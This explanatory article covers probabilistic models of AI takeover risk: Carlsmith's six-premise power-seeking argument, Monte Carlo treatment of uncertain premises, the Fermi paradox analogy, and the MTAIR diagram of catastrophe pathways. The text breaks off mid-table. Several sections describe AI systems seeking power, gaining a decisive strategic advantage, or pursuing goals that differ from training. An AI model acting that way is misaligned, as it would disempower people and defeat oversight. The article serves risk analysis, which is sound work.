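# Models that carry uncertainty through a chain of premises to estimate the probability of AI takeover

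## What is a premise chain, and what changes when its numbers become distributions?

A premise chain is a list of steps that must all occur for some outcome to happen. Each step is given a probability that assumes the earlier steps have occurred, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the outcome. Some researchers use premise chains to estimate the risk of AI takeover, an event in which AI systems take power from humanity and keep it. There are no past takeovers to count, but a chain at least splits one hard question into several smaller ones, and two people who disagree about the total can look for the step where their estimates differ.

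In the usual premise chain, each step, or link, gets a single probability. Between 2021 and 2023, several people tried replacing these numbers with probability distributions. They gave a link a range of possible values, weighted by likelihood, instead of a single figure such as 40%, and used a computer to calculate the resulting distribution for the final answer. They included members of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, a group that diagrams the arguments about AI risk, and some entrants to a 2022 essay competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. Most of the numerical work builds on one chain.

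### The six-premise argument

That chain comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capability (they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans to pursue objectives) and strategic awareness (they understand fairly accurately what they would gain by holding power over people). Carlsmith's six premises all concern the period up to 2070.

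| Link | What has to be true | Carlsmith's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
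| High-impact failure | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, a drastic cut in how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative, and he gives a short reason for each. The timelines figure is his own forecast of AI progress. For incentives, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very useful for many tasks, though he acknowledges that collections of specialised systems might do the same tasks.

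He found alignment difficulty harder to estimate because the premise is a comparison. It holds if a system that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets is much harder to build than one that would misbehave but still looks good enough to release. He thinks a system that would never seek power under any circumstances would be very hard to build, but that is a stricter standard than the premise uses. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many of the systems that would misbehave. If the premise holds, he expects less careful developers to deploy anyway and put pressure on the rest, so he gives high-impact failure 65%. He doesn't go higher partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and give some warning.

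He puts disempowerment at 40%. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control, but he thinks a world that has failed to prevent that much damage is already doing badly. He admits he has thought little about the last premise.

The 5% is a 2021 figure. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that put his total above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell which probabilities he had changed. In November 2025, when he was leaving for the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the future of the human species. That statement has no 2070 deadline and covers more than the six premises, so it is not a new estimate of the chain.

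### Why each figure depends on the ones before it

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The notation P(B | A) reads "the probability of B given A". The chance that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B | A), and the same rule extends to any number of steps:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

Carlsmith's 40% is his estimate of the probability that AI would disempower humanity if APS systems exist, people have strong reasons to build them, alignment has turned out to be hard, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. His unconditional estimate for disempowerment by this route is the running product, 5.4%.

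Confusing conditional with unconditional probabilities can cause large errors. Suppose, for simplicity, that no link can hold unless all the earlier ones do. Then the unconditional probabilities of the six premises are the running products in the table's last column. Multiplying those together would give about 0.003%, which is too low by a factor of nearly two thousand, because the early links are counted repeatedly. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates Carlsmith's premises as unconditional claims. That is fine for examining whether a premise is true, but the probabilities of those claims could be multiplied together only if the claims were independent.

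Conditioning also means that a premise's probability can change when other premises are added or removed. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens the argument to three premises, leaving out incentives, and his probability for alignment difficulty drops from 40% to 35%. He reasons that without strong incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying.

People may find it hard to condition on earlier premises. Carlsmith warns that they may fail to imagine properly what they would believe if those premises had come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Someone who gives a 20% chance that alignment is difficult has to answer the next question as if it had turned out to be difficult, without the optimism that led to the 20%.

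### Different people, very different numbers

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and give their own probabilities, and their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated the probabilities in the chain for the Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got a total of 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. He called the gap between that and Carlsmith's 5% tiny relative to the overall uncertainty.

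Two years later, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) compares their median answers with his own. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their median for the whole argument was 1%.

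Multiplying the six medians, however, gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the total that the same group reported. Some forecasters may have given totals that did not match their own links, but the two figures can differ even when everyone multiplies correctly. For example, three forecasters might each estimate two links. One answers 90% and 20%, another 20% and 90%, and the last 20% and 20%. The median for each link is 20%, and 20% × 20% is 4%. Yet two of the three forecasters have a total of 18%, so the median total is 18%. When each link has many estimates, the result can depend on whether one summarises them before or after multiplying. The later models take this kind of disagreement as input and multiply before summarising.

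### Uncertainty about a probability

An ordinary probability expresses uncertainty about whether an event will happen, but there is also uncertainty about what that probability should be.

Two coins illustrate the difference. One is known to be fair. The other comes from a workshop where half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half land heads 10% of the time, and nobody knows which sort it is. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50% for both coins. If the first three tosses of each coin land heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin but about 90% for the workshop coin. Before the tosses, the right description of the workshop coin was a distribution over two possible probabilities. Statisticians call this a second-order distribution, and some writers on AI risk call it meta-uncertainty.

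Most estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe seem closer to the workshop coin. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates as low as 10% to 20% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field) and as high as 99.99% (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy), though the people giving them probably don't all have the same event in mind. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making "a wild guess". A wild guess of 15% is still a probability of 15%, but the person who made it should expect it to change.

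A second-order distribution for a coin describes uncertainty about a fact, the coin's bias. For a one-off event like takeover, it is less clear what the distribution describes. It could be the spread of opinion across a group of experts, as in some of the later models, or one person's unsettled opinion. "I am 50% sure that I am more than 90% sure" is an odd thing to say, and Carlsmith, in a footnote on a different subject, prefers a version about what one would believe after six more months of thought. That gives the second-order distribution a definite meaning, as a forecast of one's own future opinion. He reports that his own central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations were fresh in his mind.

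Further study would not necessarily settle the probability of every premise. Carlsmith put the catastrophe premise at 95%, while the superforecasters put it at 40%. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, so a distribution over it partly reflects what people value.

### Uncertain numbers and uncertain structure

The uncertainty described so far is about the numbers in the chain. Analysts call this parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values in a model whose structure they take as given. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps the model should have and how they connect.

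Carlsmith raises some of the structural doubt himself, noting that the same catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises is false. Developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. They might deploy a misaligned system that does not look attractive. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. The product of the six probabilities is therefore a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two to allow for such cases. Other critics go further and object that splitting the argument into many required steps itself lowers the estimate.

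He also tried a different structure, a three-premise version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The match is only weakly reassuring, because he had set out to make his numbers consistent across the versions. He also doubts that the exercise did much to reduce bias, since he had spent so long thinking in terms of six premises.

### Running the chain as a simulation

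The standard tool for parameter uncertainty is Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing the inputs at random many times and recording the output each time. For a premise chain it goes like this:

1. Choose a distribution for each link. This can be a plain list of answers from a survey, or a smooth curve that the modeller fits to them.
2. Draw one value at random from each link's distribution.
3. Multiply the drawn values. The product is one simulated probability of catastrophe.
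4. Repeat the draw and the multiplication several thousand times, keeping every product.
5. Look at the whole collection: its mean, its median, how widely it spreads, and what share of it falls below some level such as 3%.

Runs can produce very different results. In an invented example, one run draws 70%, 85%, 20%, 50%, 30% and 95% for the six links, which multiply to 1.7%. The next draws 80%, 90%, 70%, 80%, 60% and 95%, which multiply to 23%. Each run produces a probability of takeover and doesn't simulate whether one happens, so together the runs form a second-order distribution for the whole argument.

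In 2021, Carlsmith made a rough attempt at this, which he reports only in footnotes, using Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that accepts ranges in place of single numbers. When he set all the links to low-end values, the total came to about 1%, and with high-end values it came to about 40%. Sampling from distributions narrowed that range a little. Some narrowing is expected if the computer draws each link separately, because extreme values then rarely coincide. For example, the chance that all six draws come from the bottom tenth of their distributions is one in a million. Carlsmith adds that his sampling missed some correlations. A person who is too optimistic about one link may well be too optimistic about the others, and separate draws leave that out.

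He did not pursue the exercise. The people who took it up later had to find out how the joint probability changes when every link is uncertain, and in particular whether it stays near the figure that single numbers give. They also had to find out which of the six links produces most of the spread in the answer.

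## What does multiplying uncertain probabilities do to the mean, the median and the spread?

If the links are independent, replacing single numbers with distributions that have the same averages leaves the mean of the simulated answers equal to the product of the original numbers. The median usually falls below that product, sometimes far below. The answers also spread out, with most clustered towards zero and a few far above the mean.

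"Independent" here means that learning that one link's probability was higher than expected would give no reason to revise another's. Each link's probability is still conditional on the earlier premises. The results are different if the uncertainties about the links are correlated.

### The mean of a product

The mean of an uncertain quantity X, which statisticians write E[X], is the average of its possible values weighted by their likelihood. If X and Y are independent, then

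E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y]

Suppose one link is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, and another is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. Their means are 40% and 60%, which multiply to 24%. The four equally likely combinations give products of 6%, 18%, 18% and 54%, which also average 24%. The two results must agree because expanding (20% + 60%)/2 × (30% + 90%)/2 gives the average of those four products. The median product is already lower, at 18%.

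The rule holds for any number of independent links. If Carlsmith's six figures are the means of six independent distributions, the mean of the simulated answers is 5.1%, no matter how wide those distributions are.

However, it is easy to change a link's mean by accident when adding uncertainty. Someone unsure about Carlsmith's 95% for the catastrophe link might replace it with an even range from 60% to 100%. That range has a mean of 80%, and this change alone lowers the total for the chain from 5.1% to 4.3%. An even range of the same width couldn't have a mean of 95%, because it would have to extend past 100%.

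### Why the median falls

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the links:

log(X₁ × X₂ × … × X₆) = log X₁ + log X₂ + … + log X₆

In a sum, draws above and below the mean can cancel out. But when a high and a low draw of a probability are equally far from the mean in percentage points, the low draw is farther from it in logarithms.

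A link that is equally likely to be 10% or 90% has a mean of 50%. Compared with a fixed 50%, drawing 90% multiplies the final answer by 1.8, while drawing 10% divides it by 5. In base-10 logarithms, these are a gain of 0.26 and a loss of 0.70, so it takes nearly three high draws to offset one low draw. With one of each, the answer is 36% of what two fixed 50% links would give.

Since no probability exceeds 1, a link with a mean of 50% can at most double the answer compared with using the mean, but it can shrink the answer by any factor. A draw of 1% divides the answer by 50, and a draw of 0.01% divides it by 5,000.

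Averaging the logarithms of this link's two possible values and converting back gives 30%, well below the link's mean of 50%. The logarithm of the whole product is the sum of the links' logarithms, so a typical run gives roughly the product you would get if each link were 30%. The mean of the product is what you would get if each link were 50%, so each added link multiplies the ratio of the mean to a typical result by about 1.7.

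### Six links at 10% or 90%

Six of these links have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations. The product depends only on how many links come out at 90%.

| Links at 90% | Product | Combinations out of 64 | Chance of this product or a lower one | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.0009% | 6 | 10.9% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.0081% | 15 | 34.4% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.073% | 20 | 65.6% | 1.5% |
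| 4 | 0.66% | 15 | 89.1% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 6 | 98.4% | 35.4% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 1 | 100% | 53.1% |

The mean is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, the same as for six links fixed at 50%. The median is 0.073%, about a twentieth of the mean. Only 7 of the 64 combinations exceed the mean, and the products nearest to it are 0.66% and 5.9%.

The last column shows how much each row contributes to the mean. The combination in which every link is 90% contributes more than half of it, and the top seven combinations contribute almost 89%. This is why the mean can stay the same while most of the answers fall. It also makes a small simulation unreliable, because a run of 50 draws has a 45% chance of missing the top combination.

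There is a similar rule for the spread. Let c be a link's standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) divided by its mean, and let C be the same ratio for the product. For independent links,

1 + C² = (1 + c₁²) × (1 + c₂²) × … × (1 + c₆²)

Each link here has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so c is 0.8. The formula gives a C of about 4.3, so the product has a mean of 1.6% and a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Relative to the mean, the product's standard deviation is more than five times as large as any one link's.

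### The Fermi paradox

The best-known use of this arithmetic is on the Fermi paradox, a puzzle the physicist Enrico Fermi raised in 1950. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the puzzle comes from multiplying single best guesses.

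"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives one chance in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars has 100 expected civilisations and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of having none. Drawing the nine factors at random instead leaves the galaxy empty 21.45% of the time. The mean number of civilisations is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But the median is about 9, and many draws give an expected number far below 1.

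Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *SSC Journal Club* (2018) simplifies the argument to a coin toss. God makes 10 billion alien civilisations if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean number of civilisations is 5 billion, but someone who knew about the coin would not be surprised to find no aliens.

The real calculation uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, as a product of seven factors:

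N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

| Factor | Meaning | Range in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| R* | New stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Fraction of habitable planets where life starts | Almost 0 to 1 |
| f_i | Fraction of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
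| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

N is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, so it can be less than 1. If N is 0.01, there is about a 1% chance that the galaxy contains any. Sandberg and colleagues treat the share of simulated values below 1 as the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy. They checked that this hardly differs from the exact calculation. They count humanity as alone in the observable universe when N is below 10⁻¹⁰.

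Their first method was a Monte Carlo simulation based on dozens of published estimates of N, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million. They split these into estimates of the separate factors, and each run drew a value for every factor from the published ones. They call each result a synthetic point estimate, which combines parts of several authors' forecasts. Almost two thirds of the original estimates had put N above 100, which makes an empty galaxy practically impossible. The synthetic estimates had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% of them were below 1, and 10% were low enough to leave humanity alone in the observable universe. The 10% figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 20%.

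For the second method, the paper sets its own distributions. Six of the factors have log-uniform distributions, in which each power of ten within the range is equally likely. The factor for the start of life has a much wider distribution. The paper argues that nobody knows how much suitable material a young planet has, how long the right conditions last, or how often chemistry turns into life, and that these unknowns together span at least 200 powers of ten. It centres the rate on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. In about half the draws life starts almost everywhere, and in most of the others it starts almost nowhere.

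With these distributions, the mean of N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before any observations of the sky are considered, they give a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The lack of any sign of aliens raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%. Failed searches for radio signals from nearby stars barely change the figures, while the absence of any alien settlement changes them a great deal. The authors conclude that being alone is plausible enough that silence should not puzzle anyone, though they do not claim to have shown that humanity is alone.

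Much of this depends on one factor, the fraction of habitable planets where life starts. When they fixed the other six factors at the most optimistic published values, uncertainty about this one was enough to give a 41% chance of an empty galaxy. *Where is everybody?*, a rebuild of the model by Lumina, the company that makes the modelling software Analytica, calls this factor's range implausibly large. The chance of an empty galaxy was 17% when Lumina fixed the fraction at 16%, and 23% when it used a modest distribution averaging about 9%, so an empty galaxy would still be unsurprising.

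The claim about the whole observable universe is weaker because the entire 38% comes from the low end of one distribution, the one for the fraction of habitable planets where life starts. The lowest values of the other six factors multiply to 10⁻⁵, so N can't fall below 10⁻¹⁰ unless that fraction is less than one in 100,000.

Lumina tried to reproduce the original paper's numbers but got 48% for the galaxy instead of 52%. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, also got 48% for the galaxy, and they got 26% for the observable universe instead of 38%. The cause is probably a difference in units. The original paper describes a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, but Lumina's formula applies the 50 to natural logarithms, which makes it about 22 powers of ten. The 2026 results also fit this narrower spread. A rough calculation with the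 wider spread gives about 52% for the galaxy and 39% for the observable universe.

Baak and Snoek also argue that the estimate should take humanity's own existence into account. The Drake equation counts every civilisation, including ours, so they think a set of values should count as refuted if it makes even one civilisation in the observable universe very unlikely. They discard draws that predict fewer than 0.051 civilisations there, the level at which the chance of at least one is 5%. This reduces the chance that we are alone to 32% for the galaxy and 2.4% for the observable universe. Whether the correction is right depends on an old dispute about whether our existence is evidence of how often life starts. Sandberg and colleagues consider it weak evidence, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet where life had started.

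### When the effect is large

The gap between the mean and the median depends on the ratio between each link's possible values, and especially on how close those values come to zero. The next table keeps six links, each with a mean of 50%, and changes only the distance between each link's two possible values.

| Each link is equally likely to be | Mean of product | Median of product | Highest product | Combinations above the mean |
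|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | None |
| 40% or 60% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 22 of 64 |
| 30% or 70% | 1.6% | 0.93% | 11.8% | 22 of 64 |
| 20% or 80% | 1.6% | 0.41% | 26.2% | 22 of 64 |
| 10% or 90% | 1.6% | 0.073% | 53.1% | 7 of 64 |

Moderate uncertainty about each link, such as between 40% and 60%, has little effect even across six links. The median falls sharply only when some of the plausible values are small. Uncertainty about a link that is certainly above 80% changes the result little, because the link's highest and lowest possible values differ by a factor of at most 1.25. A link that might be 1% or 50% can dominate the result on its own, as the probability of life originating does in the Drake equation.

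Adding uncertain links raises the ratio of the mean to the median. The product of twelve links, each either 10% or 90%, has a mean about 460 times its median, compared with 21 times for six links. Adding links whose values everyone agrees on lowers the mean and the median by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

The median of a product can be higher than its mean. Suppose each of six independent links has a 90% chance of being 80% and a 10% chance of being zero. Each link has a mean of 72%, so the mean of the product is 13.9%. But there is a 53% chance that none of the six is zero, so the median is 26.2%, nearly twice the mean. With a seventh link of the same kind, the chance that none is zero drops to 48% and the median becomes zero. Chains as short as Carlsmith's can behave this irregularly. With many independent links, the sum of the logarithms approaches a bell curve and the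 product approaches a lognormal distribution, whose median is always below its mean. Sandberg and colleagues note that their seven factors are too few for this, given that the distribution of one factor has two separate peaks.

The effect also depends on what the chain describes. If survival requires every step to go right, the same arithmetic lowers the median chance of survival and so raises the median risk.

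The fall in the low end matters for the Fermi paradox because the question there is how likely N is to be below 1. That probability is the share of the distribution below 1, and the mean of 27 million is almost no guide to it. Whether the result carries over to AI takeover depends on which summary of the distribution we use as the probability of takeover.

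## What is in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks diagram, and did it ever produce numbers?

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) diagram maps the arguments about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It covers much more than Carlsmith's six premises, including the evolution of human intelligence and the ways one AI project could overpower the rest of the world. Its builders wanted to attach probability distributions to the whole map and run it as a Monte Carlo simulation. They built software that could accept these numbers, but they don't appear to have published a probability of catastrophe from the full diagram.

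### Where the diagram came from

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, presents an earlier map of this kind. It covers one scenario, in which people build an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than they are and then takes control from them.

The diagram combines two standard tools of risk analysis. One is the fault tree, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces to the nuclear industry. A fault tree has the bad outcome at the top and branches down into the events that could produce it. At an AND gate, all of the events below must happen, while at an OR gate any one is enough. The other tool is the influence diagram, in which arrows show which uncertain quantities affect which others. It also has nodes for decisions, such as setting up boards to review risky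 research.

Near the top of their tree, six conditions must all hold:

- Self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
- People build an AI capable of starting the process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead over everyone else to dominate the world.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
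- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

So far the tree is a chain of premises, but lower down it branches into alternatives. For instance, the goals can end up unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, the theory is wrong, there is a programming error, or an adversary interferes.

The result depends heavily on which gates are "and" and which are "or". In the April 2016 version, Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but their next sentence restates this with "and". If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, containment has a 75% chance of failing under the first reading and 25% under the second.

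In another part of the tree, Modeling Transformative AI Risks labels two gates "AND/OR?" because it was unclear which type was right. It suggests giving each combination of gates a probability, which would treat structural uncertainty much like uncertainty about a number. It assigns no probabilities, because doing so rigorously would have taken much more research.

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew an informal map of the hypotheses that AI safety researchers disagreed about. The MTAIR team set out to extend that map into a quantitative model. David Manheim, Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led the project, and Cottier joined the team. The laboratory funded the first year, when members from elsewhere worked as volunteers. Later, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective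 altruism movement, funded the project, while the Future of Humanity Institute paid for Eth's work and another Johns Hopkins institute paid for Englander's.

The team published the diagram in a series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), which Manheim began in July 2021. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), followed the next June.

### How to read it

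The team drew the diagram in Analytica, the software that Lumina used for its model of the Fermi paradox. Most of the ovals and rounded rectangles are variable nodes, which stand for hypotheses or uncertain quantities. A rectangle with a bold outline is a module, which opens to show a smaller diagram. Small squares mark AND, OR and NOT relationships.

An arrow from A to B means that learning about A would change the probability of B, whether or not A causes B. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the fourth post in the series, has an arrow from the date when advanced AI arrives to the number of scientific breakthroughs needed to build it. An early date can't cause the number of breakthroughs to be small, but knowing that advanced AI would arrive soon would be a reason to think that few breakthroughs remain.

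The arrows can't form a loop, which simplifies the calculation but leaves out some feedback effects. For example, AI could speed up economic growth, which could pay for more AI research, which could speed up growth again. The team listed feedback between AI and the economy among the effects it had not captured.

### The six parts

**Analogies and general beliefs about intelligence.** The diagram starts with evidence about how hard it is to make a mind more intelligent, drawn from human evolution, human culture, the brain, the history of AI and recent machine learning. The team wanted to know how hard improvements will be around the level of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and whether they become much harder beyond that level. HLMI means machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically useful information processing that people do. The team also asked whether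 there is a ceiling on intelligence not far above the human level, and whether progress depends mainly on earlier gains in intelligence or on something slower, such as physical experiments.

The team used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method for combining evidence, to answer the questions about difficulty. Suppose a fact about evolution is twice as likely to be true if improvements are easy as if they are hard. Someone who started at 50% for "easy" would move to 67%, and then to 80% after a second fact of the same strength. The method keeps doubt about whether a fact is true separate from doubt about whether it is relevant to AI. Its weakness is that it treats the facts as independent once the answer is known. The small human genome and the brain's uniform cortex both suggest that the brain has a simple design, so treating them as separate facts could count the same evidence twice.

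The **Paths to HLMI** part estimates when HLMI will arrive and what kind it will be. It divides a project's likely budget by the price of computing to find how much computing power the project could buy each year. It then compares that amount with the needs of seven possible methods, including ordinary deep learning, simulated evolution and the emulation of a whole human brain. Each method succeeds when the last of its requirements is met, and HLMI arrives when the first method succeeds. Taking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to make the estimate too early, and taking the latest tends to make it too late. The team noted both biases but corrected neither, because it didn't know which was larger.

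It also planned to estimate the date from the record of other ambitious projects, with the formula

P = 1 / (Y + m)

Here P is the chance that HLMI arrives in a given year, Y is the number of years people have already spent trying, and m reflects how long such projects usually take. The team's example used nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer, which together had two successes in about 88 years of work, or one per 44 years, so m is 44. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so Y was 66 in 2022 and the chance for that year was 1/110, or about 0.9%. A similar comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions gave 0.3%. The team called the first example "dubious" and meant both as illustrations, but these figures are among the few probabilities in the series.

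**Takeoff and discontinuity.** The next part covers what happens around and after the arrival of HLMI. Its four outputs are whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether AI research by AI systems leads to an intelligence explosion, how fast the economy then grows, and whether many projects end up with similarly powerful systems. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the views of the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and an unnamed sceptic.

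| Output | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Economic growth | Accelerates with almost no warning | Accelerates, with some doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles every few years or more slowly |
| Many comparable projects | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

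Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but they disagree about whether one project will be far ahead when it happens. In Carlsmith's chain, that disagreement would probably appear only as different estimates for the disempowerment premise, without the reason for the difference.

**Learned optimisation.** Training can produce a mesa-optimiser, a system that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it for. In one example, developers train an AI to find its way out of mazes whose doors, including the exit, are all red. The AI learns to find red doors, so it appears to have learned the intended goal until it is put in a maze with an exit that isn't red.

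This part of the larger graph is a chain of four premises. The HLMI must contain a mesa-optimiser, its goal must match the developers' goal only in training, the mismatch must be dangerous, and people must fail to stop the system's release. If all four hold, developers are less likely to be able to correct the system later.

**Safety agendas.** The team was least satisfied with this part, which it said only loosely models a few research programmes. The programme modelled in most detail is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training powerful AI with the help of teams of weaker AI systems. In the diagram, it succeeds only if the research is finished before HLMI arrives, the resulting systems can compete on cost and ability, and the training objective is safe even for a system that achieves it perfectly. Researchers disagreed about what was in dispute over another programme,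 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on the foundations of reliable agents, so the team drew a simple placeholder for it.

The last part of the diagram, on failure modes, contains its two main outputs. "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" covers cases in which a single AI system or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, and "Loss of Control" covers cases in which nobody does. Both stop at the point of no return and don't model the catastrophe itself.

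### From human evolution to a decisive strategic advantage

One route through the diagram runs as follows:

1. **Human evolution.** Intelligence may have risen quickly in our ancestors without a large increase in the evolutionary pressure for it. If so, evolution probably wasn't solving harder and harder problems.
2. **Difficulty of improvement.** This makes it less likely that improvements beyond HLMI become steeply harder.
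3. **Intelligence explosion.** If improvements stay manageable, HLMI can design better AI, which designs better AI again. The software version of this also requires that there be no low ceiling on intelligence and no outside bottleneck.
4. **Takeoff speed.** If there is an explosion, the team assumes that economic growth accelerates along with AI.
5. **Number of leading projects.** Faster growth helps a leading project pull away from its rivals, so it becomes less likely that many projects have comparable systems.
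6. **Ability to dominate.** A large lead makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely, unless governments, laws or other AI systems prevent it.
7. **Choice to dominate.** The project must also go after that advantage. This can happen because the AI seeks influence for its own purposes, or because it obeys people who tell it to take power.
8. **Misalignment.** The AI or the people directing it must have aims that would lead to an existential catastrophe.

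The diagram counts the outcome as a catastrophe if a misaligned project gains a decisive strategic advantage. A catastrophe requires the ability to dominate, the choice to do it, and misalignment. The answers to the questions about evolution, difficulty and takeoff only make the later steps more or less likely. A slow takeoff doesn't rule out a decisive strategic advantage, and a coalition of several AI systems could gain one too.

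The team found it hard to say how large a lead would be enough. To set an upper limit, it imagined a project that grows, without attacking or manipulating anyone, until it makes up more than half of the world economy. If the project started at 0.1% of the economy and doubled in size every month while everything else stood still, it would match the rest of the world after about ten months, so a longer lead would be enough. These numbers are invented, but the team planned to do this calculation with growth rates and lead times from elsewhere in the diagram. It also noted that the real threshold could be much lower, since small groups have taken over countries by political manipulation.

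### Loss of control without a dominant system

The diagram has three versions of this outcome. In a "slow-rolling catastrophe", many AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want, and civilisation gradually and permanently goes off course. In a "correlated automation failure", AI systems that seek influence take power from humans collectively. In "Extreme Moloch", which takes its name from a term some writers use for destructive competition, AI does what its owners want, but competition between those owners destroys most of what people value.

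All three require that no project or coalition has gained a decisive strategic advantage. The first two also require misaligned HLMI and probably a society that has come to depend on AI, but extreme Moloch requires neither.

So neither output is exactly the probability of AI takeover. The decisive-advantage output includes cases where people use an obedient AI to seize the world. The loss-of-control output includes takeover by many AI systems, but also disasters in which AI never disobeys anyone. An estimate of that probability would have to combine the relevant cases from each.

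The team thought this part of the diagram was too binary. It leaves out the possibilities that humanity recovers from a temporary loss of control and that some HLMI systems are aligned while others aren't.

### How the graph differs from a product of six links

In a graph, one uncertain quantity can affect several later steps. For example, takeoff speed affects whether a project can pull ahead and whether people have time to correct a misaligned system. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and the other probabilities are as follows.

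| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading project is misaligned | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Leading project gains a decisive advantage | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Both, if independent once the speed is known | 42% | 6% | 24% |

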